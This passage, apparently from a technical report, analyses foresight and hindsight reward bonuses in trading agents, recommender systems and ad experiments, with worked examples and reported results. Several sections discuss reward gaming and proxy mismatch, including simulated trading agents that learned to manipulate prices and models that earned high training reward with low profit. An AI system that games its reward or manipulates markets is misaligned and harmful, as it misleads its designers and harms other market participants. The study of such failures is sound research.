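The training system can calculate the bonus because it replays recorded prices, but the agent never sees the later prices. In testing, Sun and colleagues calculated profits using the ordinary reward, without the bonus, so the test measures the designer's goal separately from the proxy.

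### What the tests found

Sun and colleagues used minute-by-minute records of six Chinese futures, two on stock indices and four on treasury bonds. For the stock indices, they trained the agent on May to December 2019 and tested it on January to April 2020. For the bonds, they trained it on about two and a half years of data and tested it on the eleven weeks ending 17 July 2020. They used five-times leverage, which magnifies gains and losses, and ran every experiment with five random seeds.

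On the stock indices, the agent's total return averaged 12.74% with the bonus and 8.17% without it, with standard deviations between runs of 4.65 and 5.07 percentage points. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their average made 8.39%, slightly more than the agent without the bonus. On treasury bonds, the agent made 4.79% with the bonus and 3.38% without it, with standard deviations of 0.99 and 1.28 points.

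These differences are large relative to the returns but not to the spread between runs. If the runs are independent, the gap is about 1.5 times its standard error on the stock indices and about 2 times on the bonds. Sun and colleagues report that DeepScalper beat its competitors on total return with $p < 0.01$ in a signed-rank test. Five pairs of runs can't give a $p$-value below about 0.03 in that test, so they must have compared more pairs, such as results for separate futures or days.

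A further experiment added the bonus and a side task separately. In the side task, the network also learns to predict volatility, which is how much the price will fluctuate. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return divided by the variability of returns.

| Components added to the basic agent | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 3.62% | 4.81 |
| volatility prediction | 4.05% | 5.03 |
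| hindsight bonus | 5.36% | 5.72 |
| both | 6.97% | 6.10 |

The bonus added 1.74 points on its own and 2.92 points when the agent also predicted volatility. It was the more useful of the two components in both cases.

Sun and colleagues illustrated the bonus's effect by comparing the two agents on a day when the price fell. The best simple plan that day was to go short in the morning and buy back at the end. The agent without the bonus caught local price moves well but missed the overall fall, while the agent with the bonus went heavily short near the start. Sun and colleagues conclude that it was aware of the trend in advance. One day is weak evidence for that, because an agent that tended to go short every morning would have looked just as good. Telling the two apart would require testing on both rising and falling days.

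Returns rose with the weight $w$ up to 0.1, the largest value tried. They also rose as the horizon $h$ increased from 30 to 180 minutes, then fell at longer horizons. Sun and colleagues describe training and test periods but no separate validation period for choosing these settings. They searched five values of $w$ and six of $h$, or 30 combinations, while the agent without the bonus has neither setting to tune. If they picked the best combination by its return in the test period, part of the bonus's advantage is luck.

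The short test periods are another reason for caution. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026) ranked trading agents on the actual price history and on nine alternative futures. The median rank correlation was −0.80, so the agents that did best on the actual history tended to do worse in the alternatives. The top agent on the actual history came first in only one of the nine alternatives.

### What the bonus adds up to

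Sun and colleagues don't work out what their agent optimises when it collects this bonus every minute. The derivation and worked examples below are not in their paper.

Let $\Delta_t = p_{t+1} - p_t$ be the price change in one minute. The change over three hours is the sum of 180 such changes, so each one-minute change counts towards the bonuses of 180 successive decisions. Without discounting, the trading profits and bonuses (leaving out fees) add up to

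$$\sum_t \Delta_t\,\big[\,pos_t + w\,(pos_t + pos_{t-1} + \dots + pos_{t-h+1})\,\big]$$

The true profit has only $pos_t$ in the brackets. The bonus adds $w$ times the sum of the last $h$ positions, including the present one. If the agent has held the same position throughout, the brackets contain $(1 + wh)\,pos_t$. At $w = 0.1$ and $h = 180$, training therefore multiplies the profit on a constant position by 19.

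The reward counts fees only once, but it can count price moves $1 + wh$ times. Across the settings that Sun and colleagues searched, this multiplier ranges from 1.03 to 19, and the values of $w$ and $h$ they found best give 19. At those values, an agent deciding whether to take a position for several hours gives the fee about a nineteenth of its proper weight.

The bonus can also include profits the agent never made if it holds a position only briefly. Suppose the agent buys a unit, sells it a minute later at the same price, and the price then rises by 20 over the rest of the three hours. The agent receives a bonus of 2, even though it made nothing on the trade and paid two fees. But it has no reason to seek out such trades, because it would earn more by keeping the unit.

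A more serious problem arises when the price is expected to move one way over the next minute and the other way over the next three hours. Suppose a trader is long one unit, and the price should fall by 1 in the next minute but be 20 higher than it is now after three hours. The trader can stay long and lose 1 in the first minute, or go short for that minute, make 1, and go long again in time for the rise.

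The detour is better by 2 before fees. Selling two units and buying them back costs four unit fees, so the detour is still better if the fee is below 0.5 per unit. At a price of 4,000 and the fee rate for stock index futures, the unit fee is 0.092, so its advantage after fees is about 1.63.

With the bonus, the rewards for that minute are:

- staying long: $-1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 1$
- going short: $1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1$

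The bonus makes the agent stay long at any fee, including zero. The agent gives up the gain of 1.63 and gets nothing in exchange, because it could have gone long again before the rise. In take-or-wait, taking the small reward ended the episode, so the agent had to give up one reward to get the other. Here the agent could have had both, because a trader who sells can buy back a minute later.

### Longer planning or a clearer signal

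Suppose there are no fees, the agent's orders don't affect the price, and it can switch between any two positions within a minute. Its current position then affects only the current minute's profit, because a minute later it can take any position at no cost, at a price its earlier trades didn't change. The best policy is therefore greedy. The agent goes long whenever it expects the price to rise in the next minute and short whenever it expects the price to fall.

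This is true at every discount factor, even 0, so a low one can't make the agent's objective too short-sighted in such a market. An agent that could predict each minute's change would follow the day's trend without planning, because the trend is the sum of those changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is appropriate when current actions change later states or opportunities, for example because the trader's holdings affect later trades.

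Fees do give the agent a reason to plan. In *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs*, De Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues (2012) worked out the best policy for a trader who forecasts the next price change, pays a fixed fee per unit and has a position limit. The trader should always hold the largest position allowed and reverse it when the forecast passes a threshold. That threshold is never higher than the fee, so with no fee it is zero and the best policy is greedy.

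De Lataillade and colleagues also examine a simpler rule of trading whenever the whole expected later move exceeds the fee. The hindsight bonus encourages something similar. Following this rule makes money on average, but it generally leads to trading too readily because the rule doesn't account for the option of waiting for a stronger signal.

Planning ahead matters more when a trading signal lasts longer. In simulations from *On the Effect of Alpha Decay and Transaction Costs* (2025), the best multi-period plan stayed close to a naive policy when a signal lost most of its predictive power by the next period, but planning made a considerable difference when the signal lasted longer. The best plan sometimes had higher trading costs than the naive policy, so a far-sighted agent doesn't necessarily trade less.

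DeepScalper's bonus could correct real short-sightedness when fees are high. Suppose the price is expected to rise by 0.1 a minute for three hours and the fee is 0.5 per unit. Buying one unit and selling it at the end earns 18 minus 1 in fees, or 17. An agent that considers only the next minute compares a gain of 0.1 with the 0.5 fee and doesn't buy. The bonus adds a tenth of the three-hour rise, so the agent compares $0.1 + 0.1 \times 18 = 1.9$ with 0.5 and buys.

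But the actual fees are much lower. If a future priced at 4,000 rises by 20 over three hours, it gains an average of 0.11 a minute, more than the unit fee of 0.092. Even an agent that considered only the next minute would buy, provided it could recognise the trend.

Recognising the trend is probably the hard part. Suppose the price also moves at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points a minute. The ordinary reward for holding one unit then averages 0.11, with noise of 2. The bonus multiplies the average by 19, to 2.1, but multiplies the noise by only $\sqrt{1.1^2 + 179 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1.73$, to about 3.5, because random ups and downs partly cancel over three hours. The trend in each reward is therefore about 11 times as large relative to the noise.

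For a signal that lasts one minute, the bonus multiplies the average by 1.1 and the noise by the same 1.73, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by about a third. The bonus therefore makes the agent more likely to learn slow trends than brief opportunities. Slow trends reverse less often, so the agent may also trade less and save fees. Sun and colleagues report returns and measures of risk but not how often each agent traded, which would have helped separate these effects.

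The improvement is still real. A neural network trained on noisy data won't reach the exact best policy for any objective, so a slightly wrong objective with a clear signal may well lead to higher profits than the right one with a faint signal. An agent that catches the day's trend is also less short-sighted in the everyday sense, but the improvement doesn't show that it has learned to plan further ahead.

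An experiment with the opposite kind of bonus suggests how much the noise matters. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained an agent to play a broker in a simulated market for which mathematicians had already found the best strategy, so they could use the exact $V^*$ as the potential for a potential-based bonus. With that bonus, the expected reward falls with the square of the distance between the agent's action and the best one, so the agent should need no foresight.

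The bonus made no reliable difference to the average payoff, raising it by 1.57 with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. For scale, the best strategy earns 0.13, and ordinary training reached about −7. The bonus also increased the standard deviation of the rewards by about 75%. In a separate check, the ordinarily trained agent's value estimates ranked the better of two nearby actions higher only 51.7% of the time, barely above chance. The game and the learning algorithm differ from DeepScalper's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a theoretically perfect bonus can fail when learning is this noisy.

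Wong and Campajola also found that multiplying all rewards by 100 made the results worse for every seed. DeepScalper's bonus also changes the size of the rewards, so part of its effect could come from scale alone. It would help to train two more agents, one on the ordinary reward multiplied by a constant and one on the ordinary reward with lower fees. If either achieved most of the improvement, the three-hour window would not be the main cause.

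### The end of the day and the room for gaming

The bonus depends on the price three hours ahead, but Chinese stock index futures trade for only four hours a day. For three quarters of the agent's decisions, that time falls after trading ends. Sun and colleagues don't explain which price they use in those cases, and the choice matters because the agent has to close its position every evening.

If the bonuses use a price from the next day, the agent gets credit for overnight changes that it can't earn. Suppose just before the close the agent expects the price to fall by 1 in the last minute but to be 20 higher after the next 180 minutes of trading. The rewards are the same as in the fee example, so it stays long, but this time it loses 1 and doesn't earn the later gain.

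If the bonus uses the day's closing price instead, its window shrinks as the close approaches, so it covers only price changes that the agent could still profit from. The multiplier also changes during the day, because early price moves count towards fewer earlier positions. If the price moved steadily all day, a constant position would earn about 12 times its true profit rather than 19.

The agent has little opportunity to game the bonus as the bicycle did. The bicycle could undo its progress and earn the same bonus again, but DeepScalper uses historical prices, which the agent can't change. The agent controls only its own position, so to increase its expected bonus it has to buy before prices rise and sell before they fall. This usually makes real money too, except in the cases above, where the bonus counts the wrong price changes or gives them too much weight.

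The agent could still memorise when prices rose in the training data instead of learning to recognise a coming rise. *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent whose trades don't affect prices meets nearly the same sequence of events in every episode. An agent that memorised this sequence would collect large bonuses in training but not in testing.

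In a real market, large orders move prices, and an agent can exploit this even without a bonus. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) simulated a market in which each purchase raises the price permanently, but doubling the size of a purchase less than doubles the increase. The agent had to start and finish with no holdings, so any expected profit could come only from its own influence on the price. At moderate volatility, it learned to manipulate the price profitably without being told how the market worked.

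*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes a trained agent that repeated a four-phase manipulation cycle about every 222 days and made 39% over 2,000 days. A hindsight bonus could increase such an agent's incentive to manipulate prices, because a price rise it caused would count once as profit on its holdings and again in the bonus.

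### Later trading agents

Karzanov and colleagues used a longer window for a slower task. Their agent divides money among shares, government bonds and a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Its reward is the average return of its chosen mix over the next 14 business days, minus the return of an "oracle" mix that the training system chooses using data from those days.

The reward uses the average over the window instead of the total, so it avoids DeepScalper's overcounting. Each day's return counts only once, spread across the mixes the agent chose over the preceding 14 days. Fees are still a weak point. The formula counts them only when it selects the oracle's mix, so fees on the agent's own trades don't directly reduce its reward during training.

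The testing was more careful than DeepScalper's. Karzanov and colleagues trained 20 agents for each of three periods, with separate data for validation, and never let a training window reach into later data. The average annual returns in the test periods were:

| Test period | 60/40 portfolio | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| before the pandemic | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| pandemic | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| after the pandemic | −2.6% | −0.7% |

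The agent's worst fall from a peak was smaller than the standard portfolio's in the first and last periods, but larger during the pandemic, at 26.6% against 21.6%. An agent trained on the ordinary portfolio return did well on the training data but made no profit on new data. This suggests the forward-looking reward helped, but that reward also added the oracle and a measure of risk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer window.

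In *FinPos*, Liu and Dang (2025) built a trading agent on GPT-4o that reviews its past decisions using a score based on later price changes. The score $M$ is meant to encourage "non-myopic trading behavior" and adds up the price changes over the next 1, 7 and 30 days. The next day's change is part of all three, so it counts three times.

The trader's return on Tesla shares was 54.99% with this score and 48.68% without it. Its returns on Apple and Amazon shares also improved, by about 3 and 5 percentage points. Liu and Dang varied the longest window and found that 30 days gave higher returns than shorter or longer windows. But the test covered only March and April 2025, so a 30-day window is long relative to the test period.

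The scoring rule is also flawed because it penalizes the trader for keeping a good investment, which a far-sighted trader often has to do. If the trader changes its position, it scores the new position multiplied by $M$. If it leaves the position alone, it scores $-M^2$, which Liu and Dang intended as a penalty for passivity. Suppose it already holds one share and $M$ is 20. Keeping the share is correct but scores −400, while selling it scores 0 and switching to a short position, which loses money, scores −20.

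In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to forecast later outcomes. They rated each stock each day from "strong sell" to "strong buy", based on market outcomes and adjusted for volatility, and rewarded the model for decisions that matched. This teaches the model to judge a stock's prospects, but a trader who already owns the stock can't tell from the rating alone whether changing the position is worth the fee.

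Reward and profit can differ more when the reward doesn't measure money at all. In *Quantum Reinforcement Learning Trading Agent for Sector Rotation*, Chen, Zhang and Chen (2025) trained five models to choose between sectors of the Taiwanese stock market. A model earned 1 if its chosen sector was among the ten largest by capital share at the next step, and otherwise lost 0.1. The model with the highest training reward, 2,883, had the lowest investment return, 93%. The most profitable model returned 125% with a reward of 2,737.

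A sector can stay among the ten largest without being a good investment, so a model can earn this reward without making much money. Chen and colleagues blame both overfitting and the mismatch between the reward and the real goal. They compare rewards from the training period with returns from the test period, so their comparison can't separate the two causes.

An agent can also learn from later prices without a bonus. In *EarnHFT*, Qin, Sun and colleagues trained agents to trade cryptocurrency every second. Because the agents' trades don't affect the recorded prices, a program can work backwards from the end of the record to calculate the best achievable profit, after fees, for every moment, position and action. During training, the agent learns from its ordinary rewards and is also pushed to match these values. The push weakens over time, and Qin and colleagues prove that the agent's values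 still converge to the optimal ones.

In the fee example, this method would correctly value the detour at 2 minus four unit fees. Its own weakness is that the ideal values assume perfect knowledge of future prices. On a day of random ups and downs, the best strategy under these values is to catch every move larger than the fees, which no real trader could do. The agent has to learn which of those moves it could have predicted.

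## A recommender paid for what users do after the session

A recommender system chooses the products, posts or podcasts that each user sees, and people who get poor recommendations come back less often. It therefore has more influence over its later rewards than DeepScalper, which couldn't change the prices that decided its bonus. Mazoure and colleagues describe a shop whose monthly sales equal sales per recommendation times recommendations per session (one visit) times sessions per month.

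Suppose each user sees 10 recommendations per session and visits the shop 8 times a month. If the shop makes 0.10 sales per recommendation, it sells each user 8 items a month. A system trained on immediate responses might raise sales per recommendation to 0.12 by repeating a few popular products. If users then look at only 9 recommendations per session and visit 6 times a month, monthly sales fall to 6.48 items per user.

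Reinforcement learning within each session can improve the first two factors but not the third. In an example from Mazoure and colleagues, some recommendations meet the user's present need and others show what else the shop sells. A system that treats each session as a separate episode learns to recommend only the first kind. It makes a sale in every session, but users start fewer sessions because they never discover other reasons to visit.

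Treating the whole month as one episode would count everything the user does in it, but learning takes more data as episodes get longer. Mazoure and colleagues propose Short Horizon Policy Improvement (SHPI), which keeps episodes short and adds a bonus at the end of each session equal to the user's estimated value for the rest of the month.

### The end-of-session bonus

The estimate comes from records of the existing recommender, written $\mu$. The training system fits a value function $V^\mu(x)$, which predicts the return from a user in state $x$ if the existing recommender stays in charge. It then scores each recommendation $a_t$ by

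$$A_k(x_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\gamma^m r_{t+m} + \gamma^k V^\mu(x_{t+k})\right] - V^\mu(x_t)$$

The sum covers the rewards from the next $k$ steps, with $k$ set to about the length of a session. The term $\gamma^k V^\mu(x_{t+k})$ is the bonus, and the last term subtracts what the user was already worth. If the user was worth 7 sales and there is no discounting, a recommendation that leads to one sale but leaves the user worth 6 scores $1 + 6 - 7 = 0$. One that leads to no sale but leaves the user worth 7.5 scores 0.5, so the system ranks it higher.

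This is a foresight bonus, because the system gives it before observing what the user does for the rest of the month. It can change which policy is best, even though it looks like a potential-based bonus extended over $k$ steps. The objective stops after $k$ steps, so the bonus is never subtracted from the agent's return.

Some choices of $k$ give familiar methods. With $k = 1$ and no bonus, the system is a contextual bandit, which maximises only the immediate reward. With $k$ equal to a session and no bonus, it is ordinary session-based reinforcement learning. If $k$ covers the whole month, nothing remains for the bonus to predict.

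The bonus also reflects how the existing recommender behaves. If that recommender never follows up on a user's first purchase in a new category, such purchases lead to little in the records, and $V^\mu$ gives them a low value, even though a better recommender might have made good use of them. The online version of SHPI can refit $V^\mu$ as new data arrive, which should correct this gradually.

### Four tests in simulators

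For each test, Mazoure and colleagues trained an agent, mixed random choices into its behaviour and recorded the results. SHPI and the methods it was compared with then learned only from those records.

In a synthetic task, ten possible recommendations gradually shift the user's state, and the reward depends on the accumulated shift. When 30% of the recorded choices were random, the recorded policy scored 5,125 and SHPI scored 8,411. Standard offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from records, scored 8,233. When all the recorded choices were random, SHPI still scored 8,346, while the standard method fell to 2,669 with a standard deviation of 3,085.

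Looking further ahead can harm performance on the same task. With the 30% random records, SHPI scored 8,411 at $k = 5$ and 8,097 at $k = 1$. With the full horizon, it averaged 1,499, with a standard deviation of 8,005. The full horizon is closest to the designer's goal, but its estimates were so noisy that the resulting policies were unreliable.

The next test used RecoGym, a simulator of online shoppers. Mazoure and colleagues added a long-term reward that depends on all the products a user has clicked so far. They trained each method once on clicks and once on the long-term reward, and always measured the long-term reward:

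| Method | Trained on clicks | Trained on long-term reward |
|---|---|---|
| SHPI | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| one-step neural network | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| standard offline reinforcement learning | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| bandit with matrix factorisation | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| contextual bandit | 0.11 | −0.02 |

SHPI came first when trained on the long-term reward, but did worse than two of the simpler methods when trained on clicks. The one-step neural network scored 0.25 with the long-term reward, within one standard deviation of SHPI. For most of the methods, the choice of reward mattered at least as much as planning ahead, so a bonus based on predicted future clicks doesn't help much if clicks are the wrong measure.

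The third test used three weeks of records from a live recommender, with 10,000 users, 120,000 interactions and 112 possible recommendations. The goal was to get users to renew a subscription. Mazoure and colleagues fitted a simulator to these records and ran every method in it. SHPI scored −0.29 and was the only method to beat the recorded policy, which scored −0.69. The one-step neural network scored −0.98, standard reinforcement learning −1.02 and the contextual bandit −1.53. These results depend on how well the simulator predicts users' reactions to recommendations that the real system seldom made.

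The last test used a simulator of HIV treatment with four possible treatments and 200 steps, and the paper gives the results only as charts. SHPI did better when it learned from random treatment decisions than from those of a nearly optimal policy, probably because a good policy seldom tries the alternatives. Mazoure and colleagues left live deployment to future work.

They also considered a company that has deleted its users' records for privacy reasons and kept only the value model. The company can estimate the reward for a step as $V^\mu(x) - \gamma V^\mu(x')$, the value before the step minus the discounted value after it. In the synthetic task, SHPI scored 8,350 with this estimate and 8,077 with the value itself as the reward. After the researchers added a large, slowly drifting error, the scores fell to 5,714 and −557, respectively. The first score fell less because the subtraction removes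 most of the drift.

### A lower discount factor as a learning aid

SHPI cuts the horizon off after $k$ steps. Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning (HuRL), the method in which Cheng and colleagues add a guess $h$ at $V^*$ to the rewards, shortens it smoothly by lowering the discount factor. The designer picks a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the agent trains with

$$\tilde r = r + (1-\lambda)\gamma h(s') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

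Under these settings, the value of a state satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)h(s') + \lambda\tilde V(s')\right)\right]$$

The agent still weights future value by $\gamma$, but a share $1-\lambda$ of that value comes from the guess and a share $\lambda$ from what the agent has learned. (This $\lambda$ is not the $\lambda$ used in PPO.) At $\lambda = 1$ the agent faces the original task, and at $\lambda = 0$ it only has to maximise its next reward.

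An agent with a high discount factor and no guess would be simpler to design, but it would need more data to learn. A discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ steps, while 0.5 gives 2. Cheng and colleagues note that the data needed for learning grow at least with the square of the horizon, so the longer horizon could require 100 times as much. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, needed more than 100 million samples to learn games of about 5,000 steps. A low discount factor can therefore be sensible even when the designer cares about the distant future, if something else supplies the value of later rewards.

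The price is bias, because the agent now optimises something other than the original return. Cheng and colleagues split the agent's shortfall into two parts: regret, from not fully solving the easier task, and bias, from the easier task being different. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the regret that a given amount of data leaves, but makes the agent depend more on the guess. If $h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ in every state, the bias is at most

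$$\varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, this bound is $4\varepsilon$ when the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and $100\varepsilon$ when it is 0.5. Adding the same constant to every guess changes nothing, so $\varepsilon$ measures only errors in the differences between states.

### Take-or-wait with a guess

Suppose that in take-or-wait $\gamma = 0.95$ and the agent's discount factor is lowered to $\lambda\gamma = 0.5$, so $(1-\lambda)\gamma = 0.45$. Without a guess, waiting is worth 0.0625 to the agent, so it takes the reward of 1.

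Now let $h$ equal $V^*$. After one step of waiting, $V^*$ is 1.629, so the agent immediately earns $0.45 \times 1.629 = 0.733$. The rest of the wait is worth 1.629 to the agent, which it discounts to $0.5 \times 1.629 = 0.815$. The sum is 1.548, the true value of waiting, so the agent waits. The real reward of 2 still contributes only 0.0625 of that total, and the other 1.485, or 96%, comes from the guess $h$.

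The agent's foresight therefore depends on how good the designer's guess is. Suppose the designer wrongly gives the dead end a score of 4. Entering it earns $0.45 \times 4 = 1.8$, which already beats 1.548. A potential-based bonus computed with a discount factor of 0.95 produced the same 1.8 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.5. Cheng and colleagues prove that the two methods differ only by a bonus that leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

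An agent that stays in the dead end does even better by its own objective, because it earns another 1.8 at every step. Staying for ever is worth $1.8/(1-0.5) = 3.6$. Raising the agent's discount factor reduces the attraction, but slowly:

| Agent's discount factor | Wait | Enter and leave | Enter and stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.548 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.548 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.94 | 1.548 | 0.04 | 0.667 |

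The agent waits only if its discount factor is above about 0.92, which gives up much of the saving from a shorter horizon.

Guesses that are too low are safer than guesses that are too high, because an overestimate in any state can attract the agent, while an underestimate matters mainly in states that the best policy would visit. Cheng and colleagues call a guess "improvable" if, in every state, some action has an expected $r + \gamma h(s')$ at least as high as $h(s)$. The score of 4 fails this test because the agent's best action in the dead end is to stay, which gives $0.95 \times 4 = 3.8$, less than 4. Cheng and colleagues also show that cautious methods, which assign low values where there is little data, produce improvable guesses.

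Another safeguard is to raise $\lambda$ during training, so that the guess guides early learning and then gradually loses its influence. In the chain of ten states, the values from a short-sighted policy misled the agent when $\lambda$ was 0.5, but not once $\lambda$ had risen close to 1.

Tests on simulated robots suggest that the guess and the shorter horizon work best together. In a reaching task with a reward only at the goal, HuRL learned quickly from a guess based on the distance to the goal, while the basic algorithm struggled with or without a potential-based bonus. In four other tasks, Cheng and colleagues learned the guess from records of earlier policies. Across 30 random seeds, HuRL generally learned faster than the other methods, though the gain was small for one robot, and HuRL may have settled on a worse policy for another. Lowering the discount factor without a guess gave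 no improvement. For a hopping robot, the best $\lambda$ was about 0.95, and performance dropped above 0.98.

### Measuring later effects in live products

Simulators provide the long-term reward whenever it is needed, but a company has to measure it, usually with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users see different versions of a product. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising group measured ads blindness, a slow effect in which people who have seen poor ads become less likely to click on any ad.

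A long A/B test alone doesn't isolate this effect. If version B shows more advertisements, the two groups click differently mainly because they see different pages, and small changes in that difference can be larger than the effect of changed habits. So the researchers let the test run, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same version. Any remaining difference had to come from what the users had learned.

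They also measured the change in habits as it developed, instead of waiting until the end. Each day, they gave version B to a new random sample of users who normally saw version A and compared them with users who had seen B all along.

The studies found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen or clicked before. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, used this finding to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures of an advertisement's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to. In this report's terms, that prediction is a foresight bonus. Google changed its advertising auction in 2011 to account for long-term effects, and over two years it halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

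Hohnhold and colleagues report that the mobile change benefited both users and the business, although a short test might have suggested that more ads bring in more money. They had few data points because each took months to collect. They also found the effects of page design changes much harder to predict than the effects of ad quality.

The music and podcast service Spotify put a similar prediction into the recommender itself. Its old system recommended the podcast that a user was most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, changed the score to

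$$\text{probability of a first listen} \times (1 + \text{expected number of later listening days})$$

The new system counts later listening over about 60 days. A podcast with a 10% chance of a first listen and 2 expected return days scores $0.10 \times (1 + 2) = 0.3$. One with a 5% chance and 11 return days scores $0.05 \times (1 + 11) = 0.6$, so the system ranks it higher even though fewer people will try it.

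The first A/B test covered 12 countries and gave each user a single recommendation from a short list. The analysis covered the 63% of users for whom the competing policies didn't all choose the same podcast. The new system led to fewer first listens than the old one, but its users spent 81% more minutes on the recommended podcast over 60 days and listened on 32% more days. A second test changed one row of recommendations on the home screen for nine weeks, choosing from tens of thousands of podcasts. By the eighth week, users were spending 1.7% more time on podcasts overall. The number of users who found a podcast they kept listening to rose by 5.4%.

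The drop from 81% to 1.7% comes mostly from measuring all podcast listening in the app instead of minutes on one recommended podcast. Total listening is the better check on the designer's goal, because a new podcast can replace an old one. Maystre and colleagues assume in their formula that this doesn't happen, and the rise in total listening shows that the new listening didn't just replace the old.

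Total listening was too noisy to train on. One recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of behaviour, and they compare detecting it to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health. Predicting only return visits to the recommended podcast reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. This narrower target adds some bias but removes a lot of noise, the same trade HuRL makes.

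The formula is simple because few people would have found a given new podcast by themselves. When a user already follows a podcast, much of the later listening would happen anyway, and a recommender rewarded for it would keep recommending podcasts the user already follows. Maystre and colleagues therefore subtract the listening expected without the recommendation in their general formula. They tested this version only on past records.

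Waiting 60 days for each result is also a problem for new podcasts. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a method that updates its estimate of a podcast from the listening observed so far.

### Return visits as a training target

Spotify's bonus predicts return visits to one podcast, whereas Pinterest, where people save images called pins, has tried to increase return visits to the app. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues trained Pinterest's ranking model to predict whether a user would save a pin and look at it again. They counted a revisit if the user saw the pin in their own collection the same day or tapped it there within a week. Most of the revisits were same-day views, some of which were only incidental scrolling. The team added this prediction to the score used to order pins. In a two-month A/B test with 24 million users, the number of active users rose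 by 0.1%.

They had chosen the target partly because people who returned to a saved pin sooner were active on more days in the following month. As they point out, this doesn't show that early revisits cause later activity, since active people may return sooner anyway. The A/B test is better evidence because it measured active users directly.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, searched more systematically for early signs of a lasting return to Pinterest. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers then used a model to look for behaviour that preceded this change.

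Saving pins and exploring a topic in depth were good signs that a user would become active, even after the researchers accounted for how much each user had been shown. Clicking on pins and glancing at many topics were bad signs after that adjustment, though they had seemed good before it. The model's accuracy was modest. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

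One reward adds up the user's saves, downloads and screenshots during the rest of the session, with less weight on later ones. Wang and colleagues calculate it from recorded behaviour, so it is a hindsight bonus during training. The ranking model learns to predict this reward, and the prediction serves as a foresight bonus when the model chooses pins. A pin gets credit for whatever follows it, including saves the user would have made anyway. The model compares pins for the same user, which removes only some of this error.

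In live tests, rewards for downloads and screenshots raised the number of "successful sessions" by 0.36%. A session counts as successful if the user takes at least one action such as saving, searching or opening a pin. This measure overlaps with the reward, so part of the rise is to be expected. The number of weekly active users, which isn't part of the reward, rose by about 0.1%.

The first version of a penalty for quickly abandoned pins applied to any pin that a user opened for less than a second without doing anything useful afterwards. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but the penalty drew some activity away from other parts of the app, and longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less active. The chance of a useful action rose sharply after about one second for regular users but after about half a second for the others, so the penalty had applied to some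 pins that less regular users were interested in. After the team halved the threshold for these users, successful sessions rose by 0.16% and the trends in active users were positive for both groups.

Wang and colleagues reason that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, longer sessions to quicker returns, and quicker returns to better retention. They acknowledge that the evidence linking long sessions to quick returns is observational. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner than the rest, but keen users would stay longer and return sooner whatever the recommender showed them.

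### When returning is not the same as benefiting

Return visits arrive later than clicks, but they are still a proxy. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that can maximise engagement over a very long horizon and still serve its users badly. At each step the platform recommends two items, and the user engages by choosing one. Everyone likes popular items moderately. A small minority would love niche items and the majority dislikes them, but the platform doesn't know which group a user belongs to.

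Suppose 1% of users love niche items. A user shown two popular items chooses one of them 84.5% of the time. Identifying a niche user can raise that user's rate by at most 15.5 percentage points, even though their enjoyment rises by far more. To find these users, the platform has to show everyone a mixed list, which lowers the majority's rate to 75.5%. One round of mixed lists loses about as much engagement as the platform would recover in 60 later rounds.

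A longer horizon does help here, because a platform that looks hundreds of rounds ahead would find the search worthwhile. But Besbes and colleagues prove that for any discount factor below 1, there is a minority small enough that the platform maximises engagement by never searching for it. They compare this policy with one that starts with mixed lists and adapts to the user's choices:

| Platform's discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in users' enjoyment |
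|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Users' loss under the engagement-maximising policy doesn't shrink as the platform becomes more far-sighted, but the platform has to give up less engagement to avoid that loss. At a discount factor of 0.999, it gives up almost none. The mixed policy doesn't require measuring enjoyment, so a platform willing to give up a little engagement could adopt it without surveys.

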